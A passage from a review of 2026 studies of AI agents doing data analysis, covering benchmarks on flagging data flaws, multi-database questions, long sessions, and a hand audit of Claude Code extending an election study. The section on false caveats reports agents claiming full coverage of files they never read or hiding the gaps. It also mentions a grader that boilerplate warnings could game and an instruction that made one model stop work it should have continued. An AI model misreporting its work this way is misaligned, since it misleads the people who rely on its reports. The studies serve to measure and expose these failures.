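If agents fail to report data problems mainly because they have no instruction to do so, a general request to check for problems should produce many more reports. It does for mathematics problems. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) inserted a flaw into each of 1,200 problems. In one, 10% of a library's 50 books are in German, but a later sentence gives the share as 20%. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw in 4% of the problems when it was only asked to solve them, and in 74% when the prompt also included an instruction to check for errors. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 28% to 73%.

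These gains are much larger than Haiku's and come from an instruction alone. Some of the models had noticed the contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. However, all the evidence of the contradiction fits into a few sentences of the prompt, whereas in a benefit file it may sit in two rows out of a million. Li and colleagues also gave the checking instruction only with flawed problems, so their results don't show how often it would make a model object to a sound problem.

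*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) partly supports this view. The models it tested could accurately describe an invalid checksum or a value out of sequence and then conclude that nothing unusual had happened. In one set-up, three models differed in whether they recognised a failure on their own, but all three flagged it in every case when the prompt stated that a failure had occurred. That prompt made the task easier than an analyst's request would, because it revealed that there was a failure to find.

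The evidence from PRVR itself is harder to interpret. The planning stage includes questions about data problems, but it also picks out files and organises the work, and an agent that finishes more of its work will have more to report. Some of the added caveats may also come from submissions that the stricter program would have rejected. Chen and Arifuzzaman could not adjust Haiku's caveat figures for the formatting errors, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may overstate how much more Haiku noticed.

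The keyword search is consistent and avoids relying on a second language model's judgement, but Chen and Arifuzzaman publish no comparison with human readers. It can miss a caveat phrased unusually and accept an empty one. Incomplete coverage is one of the problems to report in eight of the ten families, so an agent that ended every answer with "coverage may be incomplete" might get credit in all eight, depending on how strict the patterns are. Neither rate falls when an agent adds irrelevant warnings, so a procedure that makes a model write about more topics could raise its caveat rate for that reason alone. Chen and Arifuzzaman checked for one form of this problem by leaving out tasks that share vocabulary with the procedure's prompts, and the gain stayed between 0.125 and 0.165.

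Their statistical test indicates that the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it probably overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats 38 combinations as independent when they come from only ten data families. The procedure also did not help GPT-4o-mini or Flash-Lite. One ran out of context and the other went off task after making a plan, which suggests that an agent needs some level of skill before asking can help. All four models are now well behind the best ones, and the benchmark has no results for models from late 2026.

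### False caveats and caveats that change nothing

Tests of newer models show that an agent can give false answers about its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models collections of documents or code to review and asked them how they had scoped the review, in effect requesting the coverage caveat that DiscRun-Bench tests for. The researchers then checked the answers against a log of what each agent had read, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

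The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it still misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates may not hold for an ordinary table. In runs where the agent falsely claimed full coverage, it missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% in runs where it had opened every file.

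A model may also give a correct caveat that has no effect on its analysis. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) separated hints for finding a fault from hints for repairing it. In one case, the model correctly inferred that a missing value should be 1 but could not repair the table even with guidance. This matches the RADAR experiment in which marking the faulty cells helped far less than repairing them.

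*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the agent has to give up a planned analysis because of its own findings. Its 97 tasks are adapted from industrial quality control. In some, the agent first checks whether a manufacturing process is stable. If it isn't, a standard index of how well the process meets its specifications is meaningless, and the agent should take a different approach. Each case where the agent should stop or change course is paired with one at the same point in the work where the data allow it to continue, so an agent can't do well by always stopping.

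Thirteen models took the right route in 92% of cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of cases where they should have stopped or taken a detour. In 272 of the decisions that called for a stop or a detour, the model had correctly reported the result of the failed check, yet in 201 of these it ran the forbidden analysis anyway. This strict measure counts running the analysis as an error even if the report doesn't use the result. Certified quality experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the models relied on invalid evidence in about 47% of the decisions that called for a stop or a detour.

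Peng and colleagues also tested the remedy implied by the "not asked" explanation by telling the models that a justified stop counts as completing the task. The accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest case for that explanation, rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or changed course. It also became too cautious, and its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. The other twelve models stayed below 50% on the decisions to stop, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve. In a follow-up on 32 tasks, stating the statistical rules outright worked better for DeepSeek, which reached 44% with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The same rules lowered Astra's accuracy by 42 points on analyses that it should have continued.

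## Analyses that span several databases and many steps

A benefit office might keep its recipients in one database, its payments in another and its caseworkers' notes in a third. An agent that needs all three has to find the right tables, reconcile their identifiers, extract facts from the notes and use each result in the next step. A mistake at any point can make the final figure wrong, even if every later step is correct.

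### Questions across four database systems

In March 2026, Ma, Shankar and colleagues introduced the Data Agent Benchmark in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* with 54 questions, and later expanded it to 104. They interviewed companies in six industries that use a commercial data agent, then wrote questions that include the difficulties those companies described. Every question requires data from at least two databases, and the benchmark uses four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB). In 73% of the questions, the same identifier has different formats in different tables. In 84%, the agent has to extract facts from text, and 62% require specialist knowledge, such as knowing that share prices need to be adjusted for stock splits.

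The 17 datasets cover subjects such as book reviews, patents, cancer patients and US government contracts. As in RADAR, the researchers started from public data and damaged most of it themselves. A script compares the agent's answer with the correct one and allows for small spelling differences.

Three agents tried each question five times. GPT-5.5 was right in 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. Each model ran in a different software set-up, so the ranking reflects the set-ups as well as the models. None of the three was among the strongest models by late 2026.

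The benchmark reports pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, this is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that gets a question right in two of five attempts has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@3 of 90%. GPT-5.5, the best agent, reached a pass@5 of 70%, so it failed to answer roughly three questions in ten correctly in five attempts. In the first version of the benchmark, which tested older models, no agent got above 69% even with 50 attempts.

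These higher figures overstate what a user would get from running an agent several times, because the user would have to choose among five answers without the answer key that the scoring script uses.

### Identifiers that almost match

In one task, the agent has to find the English-language works of fiction with a perfect average rating. The book titles are in PostgreSQL and the ratings are in SQLite, so it has to combine the two. Ma and colleagues changed the identifiers so that book 123 is "bid_123" in PostgreSQL and "bref_123" in SQLite. The identifier columns also have different names, `book_id` and `purchase_id`.

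Joining the tables directly returns no rows because no "bid" value equals a "bref" value. An empty result is easy to notice, and removing both prefixes fixes the problem. All three agents did well on the three questions about books, with 93% of attempts correct.

Identifiers written inconsistently from row to row are more dangerous. In the government contracts data, Ma and colleagues corrupted individual values in a column that links tables by adding prefixes, stray spaces, special characters and errors typical of scanning software. Here is an invented example with four contracts, each worth more than $1 million.

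| Number in the first database | Number in the second | Exact join | Join after removing spaces and prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4501 | 4501 | Match | Match |
| 4502 | 4502 followed by a space | Lost | Match |
| 4503 | ref_4503 | Lost | Match |
| 4504 | 45O4, with the letter O | Lost | Lost |

If asked how many contracts exceed $1 million, an agent would report one after the exact join and three after the partial repair. The code runs both times, and both numbers look plausible. The count of three is more misleading because the agent has found a problem and fixed most of it. A cruder repair that keeps only the digits would turn "45O4", which contains a letter O, into 454. If another contract has that number, the record would be matched to the wrong contract instead of being left unmatched.

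Ma and colleagues report that agents given no hint about the damaged contract identifiers never discovered the damage, made fewer queries and returned wrong answers. This can't be true of every contract question, because without hints Claude still scored 40% on this dataset (up from 34% with hints), Gemini 42% (up from 40%) and GPT-5.5 38% (down from 50%). Some of the questions probably have the same answer with or without the lost rows.

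The agents normally received both a description of the databases and hints about their faults. Taking these away changed the average scores very little.

| Agent | Description and hints | No hints | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

Hints can greatly help or hurt on individual questions, which the averages don't show. On three questions about music sales, which require recognising the same song in different records, GPT-5.5 scored 67% with hints and 27% without, and Gemini scored 73% and 27%. But each hint covers a whole dataset, so it can mislead an agent whose question doesn't involve the fault it describes. In one case, an agent had the right answer, read a hint about damaged identifiers, assumed it had missed something and changed its answer to a wrong one.

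### Right data, wrong calculation

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 196 runs that finished with a wrong answer. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to using the wrong data. So in most of these runs, the agents found the right tables and columns but chose the wrong calculation or made mistakes in carrying it out.

The exact split between the two main causes is uncertain. GPT-5.4 classified the same runs and put faulty implementation at 44% and wrong plans at 42%. When one of the researchers labelled 30 runs by hand, the labels matched GPT-5's fully in 20 and partly in three. Both models and the researcher still ranked the causes in the same order.

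On the book questions, one agent fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books, although nothing in the question called for a limit. Programmers often add such limits while exploring a table, and if one stays in the final query, the result covers only part of the data and no error appears. In another run, the agent looked for each book's language in the title, author, category and description, but not in the "details" column where it was recorded. This counts as a wrong data error even though the agent used the right table.

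A third agent had to find the decade whose books have the highest average rating. It averaged each book's ratings and then averaged those results across books. If one book has 98 ratings averaging 4.0 and another has two ratings of 5.0, this method gives 4.5, while averaging all 100 ratings directly gives 4.02. Ma and colleagues wanted the average over all ratings and classed the agent's method as a wrong plan, although the question's wording arguably allows either.

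### A publication year taken from an ISBN

To find a book's decade, an agent needs its publication year. Ma and colleagues removed the column for the year from the benchmark and had a language model write the date into a sentence in the "details" column. The same text can contain the book's ISBN, the long number that identifies an edition.

Agents nearly always extract such facts with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. One agent searched for any four digits beginning with 19 or 20. In the entry for a book published in 2004, the pattern matched both "2004" and the "1932" in its ISBN. The code then kept the smallest match, so it assigned the book and its ratings to the 1930s instead of the 2000s.

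Every step produces a valid value, and 1932 is a plausible year for a book, so a check for missing or impossible years would not catch the error. Requiring the four digits to stand alone would prevent this mistake, but a page count of 1,984 could still be mistaken for a year if the text omits the comma.

In the cancer data, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and gave patients the wrong sex. The same error would happen in a benefit file if an agent searched caseworkers' notes for "employed", which also matches "unemployed".

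A pattern can also match too little. Dates in the patent data appear in many forms, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents' patterns covered them all. All three agents scored zero on the patent questions in the main test. A language model can read both dates easily, but the agents wrote patterns instead of having a model read each row. Only Claude used a language model for extraction, and only on news articles.

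### Government tables and their documentation

Ma and colleagues planted most of the faults in their data, whereas Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, used government files as they found them. Their benchmark, DataGovBench, published in July 2026, has 211 sets of questions on data from portals such as Data.gov. The tables average about 210,000 rows, and the largest has 11.9 million.

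The best system, Gemini 2.5 Flash with an agent that revises its own code, answered every part correctly in 39.3% of the question sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 38.9%. Text answers had to match the reference exactly, so some failures may be due to formatting.

Wrong tables caused only 4.3% of the Gemini agent's errors, and misread documentation caused 3.9%. An agent can still easily choose the wrong table when the file names don't describe the contents. Indiana's arrest data, for example, come in quarterly files, which the benchmark gives names like `data9.csv` (third quarter of 2022) and `data37.csv` (third quarter of 2015). Only the accompanying notes give the periods. An agent that opens the wrong file gets the right columns and believable numbers for another year.

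An analyst who skips the same notes could misread the data in several ways. An arrest for driving under the influence counts under both "Drug" and "Traffic", so adding up the categories gives more than the total. About 7% of offences have no category yet. Court outcomes arrive roughly seven months after the arrest, so recent arrests look as if they seldom lead to a conviction.

The share of documentation errors is low partly because of how Hasegawa and colleagues chose their questions. They started with 1,840 candidates and discarded 550, about 30%, because the data dictionary that explains the columns was missing or inadequate. They dropped another 354 as ambiguous. An analyst with a real file can't discard a question for these reasons, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where documentation matters most.

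Most errors were more ordinary. In 32.4% of them, the agent failed to apply a condition that the question left unstated. For example, it might add a population table's total row to its rows for men and women, much as agents in TrustDABench counted summary rows as observations. Another 23.2% came from faulty conversions, such as reading a day as a month or leaving "1,234,567" as text.

A further 8.7% occurred when the agent used a wrong answer from an earlier part of the same question. In most of these cases, the code for the later part was correct.

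### Mistakes that carry forward

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) studies this problem in much longer analyses. It turns public data-analysis notebooks into 68 tasks with 2,225 requests in total, or about 33 per task. The agent works in one continuous session, and its code, variables and earlier results remain available. On average, the earliest request that a new one relies on came 11.3 requests before it.

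The agent must keep track of which rules currently apply. The examples in the table come from an invented session in which a benefit office has told the agent to leave out recipients who have died. The last column gives five models' average accuracy on each type of request in the benchmark.

| Type of request | Invented example | Rule the agent should use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Count people as employed if they have wages in any quarter | Any quarter | 44.4% |
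| Update | From now on, require wages in two quarters | Two quarters, until further notice | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | What would the rate be if we required all four? | Four quarters, for this answer only | 28.5% |
| Rollback | Give me the rate under our original rule | Any quarter again | 22.2% |

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recipients have died and have no wages on file, 480 have wages in at least two quarters, and 300 have wages in all four. After the counterfactual request, the office asks for the current employment rate. The right answer is 480 ÷ 950, or 50.5%. An agent that keeps the temporary rule reports 300 ÷ 950, or 31.6%, and one that fails to exclude the dead reports 480 ÷ 1,000, or 48.0%. Nobody would notice the second error from the number alone, and it would affect every later breakdown by region or age.

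The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45% on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.50% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.56%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task.

Small error rates can cause a steep decline. If an answer depends on 12 steps and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the answer is right only 54% of the time. But later requests also tend to be harder, since they can draw on more earlier results and more rule changes. The 47 points therefore reflect both inherited mistakes and harder questions.

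Xu and colleagues had a coding agent classify a sample of the failures. Depending on the model, between 52% and 69% of them were caused by the length of the session. Most often, a step was correct in itself but started from a wrong earlier result. Applying the wrong version of a rule was also common, while forgetting earlier information was rarer. When people labelled 200 of the failures without seeing the agent's labels, they agreed on 81.5%.

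The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents explored and checked less and relied on what they had already built. If so, they become less likely to catch an early mistake as more results come to depend on it.

One possible remedy is to clear the agent's variables partway through and make it rebuild them from the conversation. When Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, scores improved slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell considerably where it had been doing well. They grouped the tasks by their scores in the original run, so part of this pattern would appear even if clearing the variables had no effect. Scores that are unusually low or high by chance tend to move back towards the average in a second run.

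### Describing the data before using them

If agents misread columns and choose the wrong tables, an accurate description of the data should help. Hasegawa and colleagues found some support for this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31.0% when it saw the first ten rows of each table, and 36.0% with a short summary of every column, including its type, range of values and share of blanks. Showing it up to 200 rows along with the basic column information lowered the score to 27.5%.

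In *OGDA* (November 2026), Zhang, Tsang and colleagues had agents write the description themselves. One agent inspects the files and proposes what each column means and how columns in different files relate. A second agent tests these proposals against the data and rejects those that fail. The system also records lessons from the process, such as quirks in a particular file.

The agent that later answers questions must use this description, which Zhang and colleagues call an ontology. Before its code can open a file, the agent has to read the description of the file's structure, if there is one, and add the file to an explicit list. The table shows scores on KramaBench, a set of 104 tasks over about 1,700 files. KramaBench is a different test from the Data Agent Benchmark, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.

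| Model | Simple coding agent | Best other agent | OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.40 | 62.18 | 73.00 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.83 | 58.08 | 68.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 44.13 | 49.66 | 52.96 |

With DeepSeek, most of the gain appeared only when the agent had to use the description. The simple coding agent scored 60.94 when it could consult the description but didn't have to, 4.5 points more than without it. The full system scored another 12 points higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to requiring the agent to use the description, but the two versions also used different agents, so other features may have contributed. Accepting every proposal without testing it lowered the score by 6.4 points.

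With DeepSeek, the system outscored its rival DatawiseAgent despite finding slightly fewer of the right files. Its code named 58.5% of the files the tasks needed, compared with 60.5% for DatawiseAgent, which scored only 56.83. As in the Data Agent Benchmark, finding the right data was only part of the task.

A second agent caught a mistake when it tested the first agent's description of a spreadsheet of sediment-core measurements. The spreadsheet contains several series side by side, each with its own column headed "Age_ky". The first agent had loaded the file with pandas, which renames repeated headers, and described it as having a single age column. The second agent read the original header row, found three more age columns and rejected the description. The system then stored a warning about the repeated name.

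The task was to find the calcium concentration at the point in the core where a measure of dust was lowest, using a wetness index to break ties. Two rows tied for the lowest dust value. The answering agent first mistook one of the age columns for the wetness index and got 197,141 parts per million. It then noticed that the values were ages, moved one column to the right and got the correct 207,879. The wrong answer would have been about 5% too low, and nothing in it would have shown that an age had decided the tie. The stored warning may have helped the agent catch the mistake, but the agent had also printed the column headers itself.

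### When the reference answer is wrong

All these scores depend on the benchmark's answers being correct. Zhang and colleagues examined the runs in which their system got less than full credit. On KramaBench, 68% of these runs contained a real mistake, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. In the rest, either the answer was right or nearly right but in the wrong format, or the reference answer or the grading was wrong.

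The problem was larger on DiscoveryBench, where an agent has to arrive at the finding of a published study. Zhang and colleagues blamed the reference answer or the grader for 40% of the cases where their system lost credit. Some reference answers contradicted the data or the benchmark's own code, some included claims that the question hadn't asked about, and others rested on a debatable convention. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred. They were also judging their own system, though they required concrete evidence before blaming the benchmark.

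Grading mistakes can raise scores as well as lower them. In LongDS-Bench, a language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference. People checked 450 of these grades and found that the model had accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected nine right ones.

Adding errors to clean data, as Ma and colleagues did, helps prevent wrong reference values, but the question can still be ambiguous. The agent that averaged each book's ratings first got no credit, though a person who asked for "the highest average rating" might have wanted that.

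## An election study extended by an agent and audited by hand

Unlike a benchmark, a real study updated by an agent has no answer key, so a thorough check requires a person to redo the work. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports one such check. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code extend a paper on voting by mail that he had co-written in 2020. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then rebuilt the new data by hand.

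### The original study

*Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share* (Thompson, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a county mails a ballot to every registered voter. Counties in California, Utah and Washington switched to this system in different years, so the researchers could compare counties that had switched with counties in the same state that had not.

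The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose turnout rises from 50% to 55% in counties that switch, and from 50% to 53% in the rest of the state. The estimated effect of the policy is the difference between the two increases, or 2 points. With many counties and elections, a regression does the same job:

*Y* = *β* × *VBM* + county effect + state-and-election effect + error

*Y* is turnout, or the Democratic share of the two-party vote, in one county and election. *VBM* is 1 if the county has opted into its state's mail-voting programme and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the state-and-election effect accounts for anything that affected a whole state in a given election. *β* is the estimated effect of the policy, where 0.01 means one percentage point.

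The simplest version of this regression estimated a Democratic gain of almost 3 points, but some of that reflected trends that began before the switch. When Thompson and colleagues let each county follow its own curve over time, the estimate fell to 0.7 points. Turnout rose by about 2 points. The data ended in 2018, when only five of California's 58 counties had switched.

### An hour for the agent, days for the audit

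Hall began by giving the paper and its code to Claude in an ordinary chat and asking for a plan. The plan became a long instruction file for Claude Code, with web addresses for the data and a list of analyses to run. The agent worked through the file in stages, tested each stage and asked whether to continue. Hall told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that almost all he did was say yes.

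The agent took less than an hour to rerun the original analysis, collect election results and population figures up to 2024, work out when each California county had switched, run the regressions and write a paper. Hall estimates in Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution* that the computing cost about $10, and says a very skilled graduate student would probably need two full days for the same extension. He released the agent's paper on 3 January 2026.

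Straus loosely followed the same instructions but used no AI. In Not Another Politics Podcast's *The Future of Empirical Research in the Age of AI* (2026), he says he avoided looking at the agent's work on the counties until he had done his own. He took results from state websites and the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, and he copied Utah's from news sites because the state's file was awkward to use. He then read the agent's code line by line. Straus had no part in the 2020 paper, but the audit was not fully independent because Hall commissioned it and co-wrote its summary.

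### What the agent got right

Hall reports in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that all twelve coefficients in the original paper's two main tables came out exactly as published. Straus got the same figures with different software. Agents can now often reproduce published results when they have the study's data and code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code with a later model fully reproduced 78% of 54 papers, and OpenAI's Codex reproduced about 36%.

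Collecting new data is harder, and the agent did most of that well too. It found the right first election for 29 of the 30 California counties on the list. It recorded Imperial County as switching in 2024, but the county didn't vote to switch until July 2025. Straus made the same mistake at first because the state's website was confusing, and corrected it after reading a press release.

The agent's vote shares and turnout figures correlated with Straus's at above 0.999 for the elections that both collected. The correlation doesn't cover elections that only one of them collected.

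### The missing rows

Each row in the vote-share data is one race in one county. The agent had 2,376 rows and Straus had 2,609.

| Rows | Agent | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, up to 2018 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| New races that both collected | 349 | 349 |
| Washington: governor 2020 and 2024, Senate 2024 | 0 | 117 |
| Utah: governor 2020 and 2024, Senate 2024 | 0 | 87 |
| California: vote on recalling the governor, 2021 | 0 | 58 |
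| Utah: Senate 2022 | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 2,376 | 2,609 |

The agent missed 262 rows that Straus had and included 29 that he left out, a net difference of 233 rows. The missing rows are a tenth of Straus's file but 43% of the 611 rows he added to the original data.

Some of these differences are matters of judgement. In a recall, voters decide whether to remove the governor. Straus counted "yes" votes as Republican and "no" votes as Democratic, but another analyst might reasonably leave the recall out. In Utah's 2022 Senate race, the agent counted the independent Evan McMullin as a Democrat, and Straus did not. The other 204 rows, from Utah and Washington, are harder to excuse, because the original paper used races of this kind and Hall says the instructions covered them.

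An error of omission like this is hard to see in the finished table. A race that the agent never downloaded leaves no row, not even the blank that a failed left join would leave, so a reader would have to know how many rows to expect. Washington has 39 counties and held six relevant races, so it should have 234 rows, but the agent had 117. Hall asked other AI systems to check the agent's work carefully, and none of them found the missing races or the error about Imperial County.

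Testing the code did not help either, although Hall's standing instructions to the agent require it. A script that downloads only one race per state can run without errors. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found the same limit in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*. Using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all failures in which a script stopped or returned incomplete results, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value.

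### Why the main estimate barely moved

With a curve for each county, the agent estimated the effect on the Democratic vote share at 0.003, and Straus estimated it at 0.004. The omissions had little effect on the estimate because every county in Utah and Washington mailed ballots to all its voters by 2020. *VBM* is therefore 1 in all 204 rows missing from those states, and there is no county without the policy for comparison in those elections. The rows can still affect *β* slightly, because they help to establish each county's usual level and trend.

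The same omission in California could have changed the result, because some counties there had adopted the programme by 2020 and others had not. Suppose adoption adds 1 point to the Democratic share in presidential races and 3 points in races for governor. With equal numbers of both, the regression would give about 2 points, but an agent that skipped the governor's races would report 1.

The omission would also have affected anyone who used the agent's file simply to find the average Democratic share in Washington's races since 2020, because they would have averaged only three of the six races.

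The small gap between 0.003 and 0.004 is therefore weak evidence that the agent's data were complete. Straus and Hall also did not separately test the gap's several possible causes, which include the recall, McMullin and Imperial County.

### Turnout without the midterms

Thompson and colleagues defined turnout as all ballots cast divided by the number of citizens of voting age. The agent counted only votes for president. That leaves out voters who skipped the presidential race, and it gives no turnout figure for midterm elections.

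The agent had the vote totals and population figures for 2022 but never calculated turnout from them, which left out 97 rows, 58 in California and 39 in Washington. These and the 58 missing rows from the recall account for the whole difference between the agent's 1,492 turnout rows and Straus's 1,647.

Three-quarters of these missing rows are in California, the state where they could matter most. The agent's and Straus's estimates differ more for turnout than for vote share. With a straight-line trend for each county, the agent estimated the turnout effect at 2.0 points and Straus estimated it at 1.5. The missing rows probably explain part of the gap, though the changed definition may also have contributed.

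Straus and Hall also fault the agent for keeping poor records of how it collected the data and why it made its choices. They add that the instructions may not have been specific enough about this.

### A column that changed its meaning

The most consequential problem concerns *VBM*, a column that the agent filled in almost perfectly. For California, it records whether a county had adopted the Voter's Choice Act, a 2016 law that let counties choose to mail every voter a ballot. Up to 2018, counties began mailing ballots to all their voters when they adopted the act.

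That stopped being true in the pandemic. The state law AB 860 guaranteed every voter a mailed ballot for the 2020 general election, and AB 37 made this permanent. *California's Ballot Tracking Service*, from the National Vote at Home Institute, confirms that every registered voter in the state has received one since then. But the agent's column still had a 0 for counties that had not adopted the Voter's Choice Act, as if their voters had not been mailed ballots.

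According to a report from Claremont McKenna College, the act also brought countywide vote centres and more places to drop off a ballot, so adoption still changed how people could vote after 2020. For the later elections, the regression compares two groups of counties whose voters all get a ballot by mail but have different options for voting in person or returning it. The estimate *β* therefore mixes the effect of mailed ballots before 2020 with the effect of these other changes afterwards.

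Straus ran the regressions twice, once with the adoption dates and once with every California county coded 1 from 2020 onwards.

| Estimated effect | Original, to 2018 | Agent, to 2024 | Audit, adoption dates | Audit, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic share, no county trends | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Democratic share, straight-line trends | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
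| Democratic share, curved trends | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Turnout, no county trends | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, straight-line trends | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Turnout, curved trends | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The main estimate rises from 0.004 to 0.009, a much bigger change than the one between the agent's data and Straus's. An effect of 0.9 points is still small and only weakly distinguishable from zero, but it is three times what the agent reported.

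Calling 0.009 the correct answer would be too simple, because the new elections provide little evidence about the effect of mailing ballots, however carefully the data are collected. Once every California county is coded 1 from 2020, every county in the three states has the policy in those elections. Straus notes that this removes the main source of variation after 2020.

Another of Straus's regressions fits the idea that the column's meaning had changed. He estimated the effect of adoption separately before and after 2018, which requires the adoption dates. With curved trends, the effect on turnout fell from 2.3 points to 0.5. A drop would be expected if voters in the comparison counties were also getting ballots by then, although the pandemic could have contributed. The agent had been told to make this comparison but skipped it.

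### Whose mistake was it?

In the interview with Grossmann, Hall defends the agent's coding. It applied the definition it had, and he thinks most research assistants would have done the same. He thinks only a "perfect" assistant would also have pointed out that the definition no longer made sense. A similar suggestion in the discussion on Not Another Politics Podcast is that the agent might have noticed the problem if the instructions had named voting by mail as the policy of interest and adoption of the act as just the way to measure it.

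The 2020 paper is partly responsible. Thompson and colleagues describe the policy as mailing every voter a ballot, but their variable records whether a county opted into its state's programme. Both descriptions applied to the same counties until 2018, so the researchers had no reason to choose between them.

An error in the instructions still counts against the AI system, because Claude wrote them. Claude worked from a paper whose abstract defines the policy as one "under which every voter is mailed a ballot". The question of whether California's rules had changed since 2018 did not come up in the chat that produced the plan or while the agent carried it out.

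It is probably fairest to say that the agent inherited the definition and failed to add a caveat. If it had noted that all Californians had received ballots since 2020, Hall would have known that the extension needed rethinking. In their summary, Straus and Hall call the omitted races the agent's most important error and do not mention the change in the law. Missing that change was the more important error, judged by the effect on the main estimate.

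### Weaker work on new analyses

The instructions also asked for analyses that were not in the 2020 paper, and the agent did much worse on these. It dropped the county trends, although including them had just cut the estimated Democratic gain from 2.4 points to 0.3. Its table of robustness checks, which should show whether a result survives reasonable changes in method, started from the version without trends. The agent therefore tested the estimate the original authors had already argued against. It was also supposed to try leaving out 2020, the pandemic election, but left out 2024 instead.

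The agent's paper and code don't match for one analysis, an event study, which estimates an effect separately for each election before and after a policy begins. According to the paper, the event study covers only California counties that eventually adopted the act, but the code has extra steps to include counties that never did. Straus could not work out exactly what the agent had done.

Vague instructions were again partly to blame, since the request for robustness checks included "placebo tests, if applicable" and little explanation. Hall, who works on election administration, says the new analyses were not out of place for a typical paper in the field, but that he would have told a student to redo them.

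### How favourable a verdict?

Straus and Hall conclude that the agent did "a remarkably good job" of extending the main results and that its small mistakes were the kind people also make. They still think such work needs expert oversight.

Little evidence supports the comparison with people. Straus repeated the error about Imperial County, but nobody gave the whole task to a research assistant and counted the mistakes. The audit doesn't show whether a careful assistant would also have skipped six statewide races in Utah and Washington.

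Straus's version isn't a perfect standard for checking the agent's work either. He used a single five-year population estimate for all the new elections, whereas the original study used each year's population. He and the agent both added California's presidential results from 2020 and 2024, although the earlier California data cover only races for governor, according to the 2020 paper. Because both made this choice, comparing their versions cannot reveal any problem with it.

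Hall calls the task close to a best case, because the agent could copy an existing design and use well-structured public data. The agent also ran only once, and another run might have missed different races. Hall planned audits of other papers, with several agents and different prompts.

Early replies were mostly positive. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026), who had begun trying Claude Code partly because of Hall, called it a likely game-changer for social scientists. Quantitative Peace's *Publish or Perish* (2026) noted that an informed user could correct the mistakes. That is true of the errors Straus found, but finding them took him days of work.

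Hall remained enthusiastic, but in a document excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research* (2026), he says he has seen Claude make "a whole bunch more" mistakes since January. Few other people seem to have looked for errors in the extension. Seventy people copied its public code and data, but when Hall had Claude Code inspect the copies, it found that almost nobody had changed anything.

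## The same hospital records analysed many times

Straus spent days checking an election study that an agent had extended in less than an hour. Running the agent several more times and comparing the results would take much less work, but this only catches errors that differ from run to run, and agents often repeat the same ones. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse one set of hospital records many times, and several errors recurred unchanged.

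The records come from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They cover 7,802 patients who began treatment between 2008 and 2020 for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Doctors treat it with repeated eye injections and measure sight by how many letters a patient can read on a chart. Fu, Keenan and colleagues had already analysed these records in *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years* (2020) and published the data and code, which gave the new study a reference for comparison. Three of the researchers worked on both studies.

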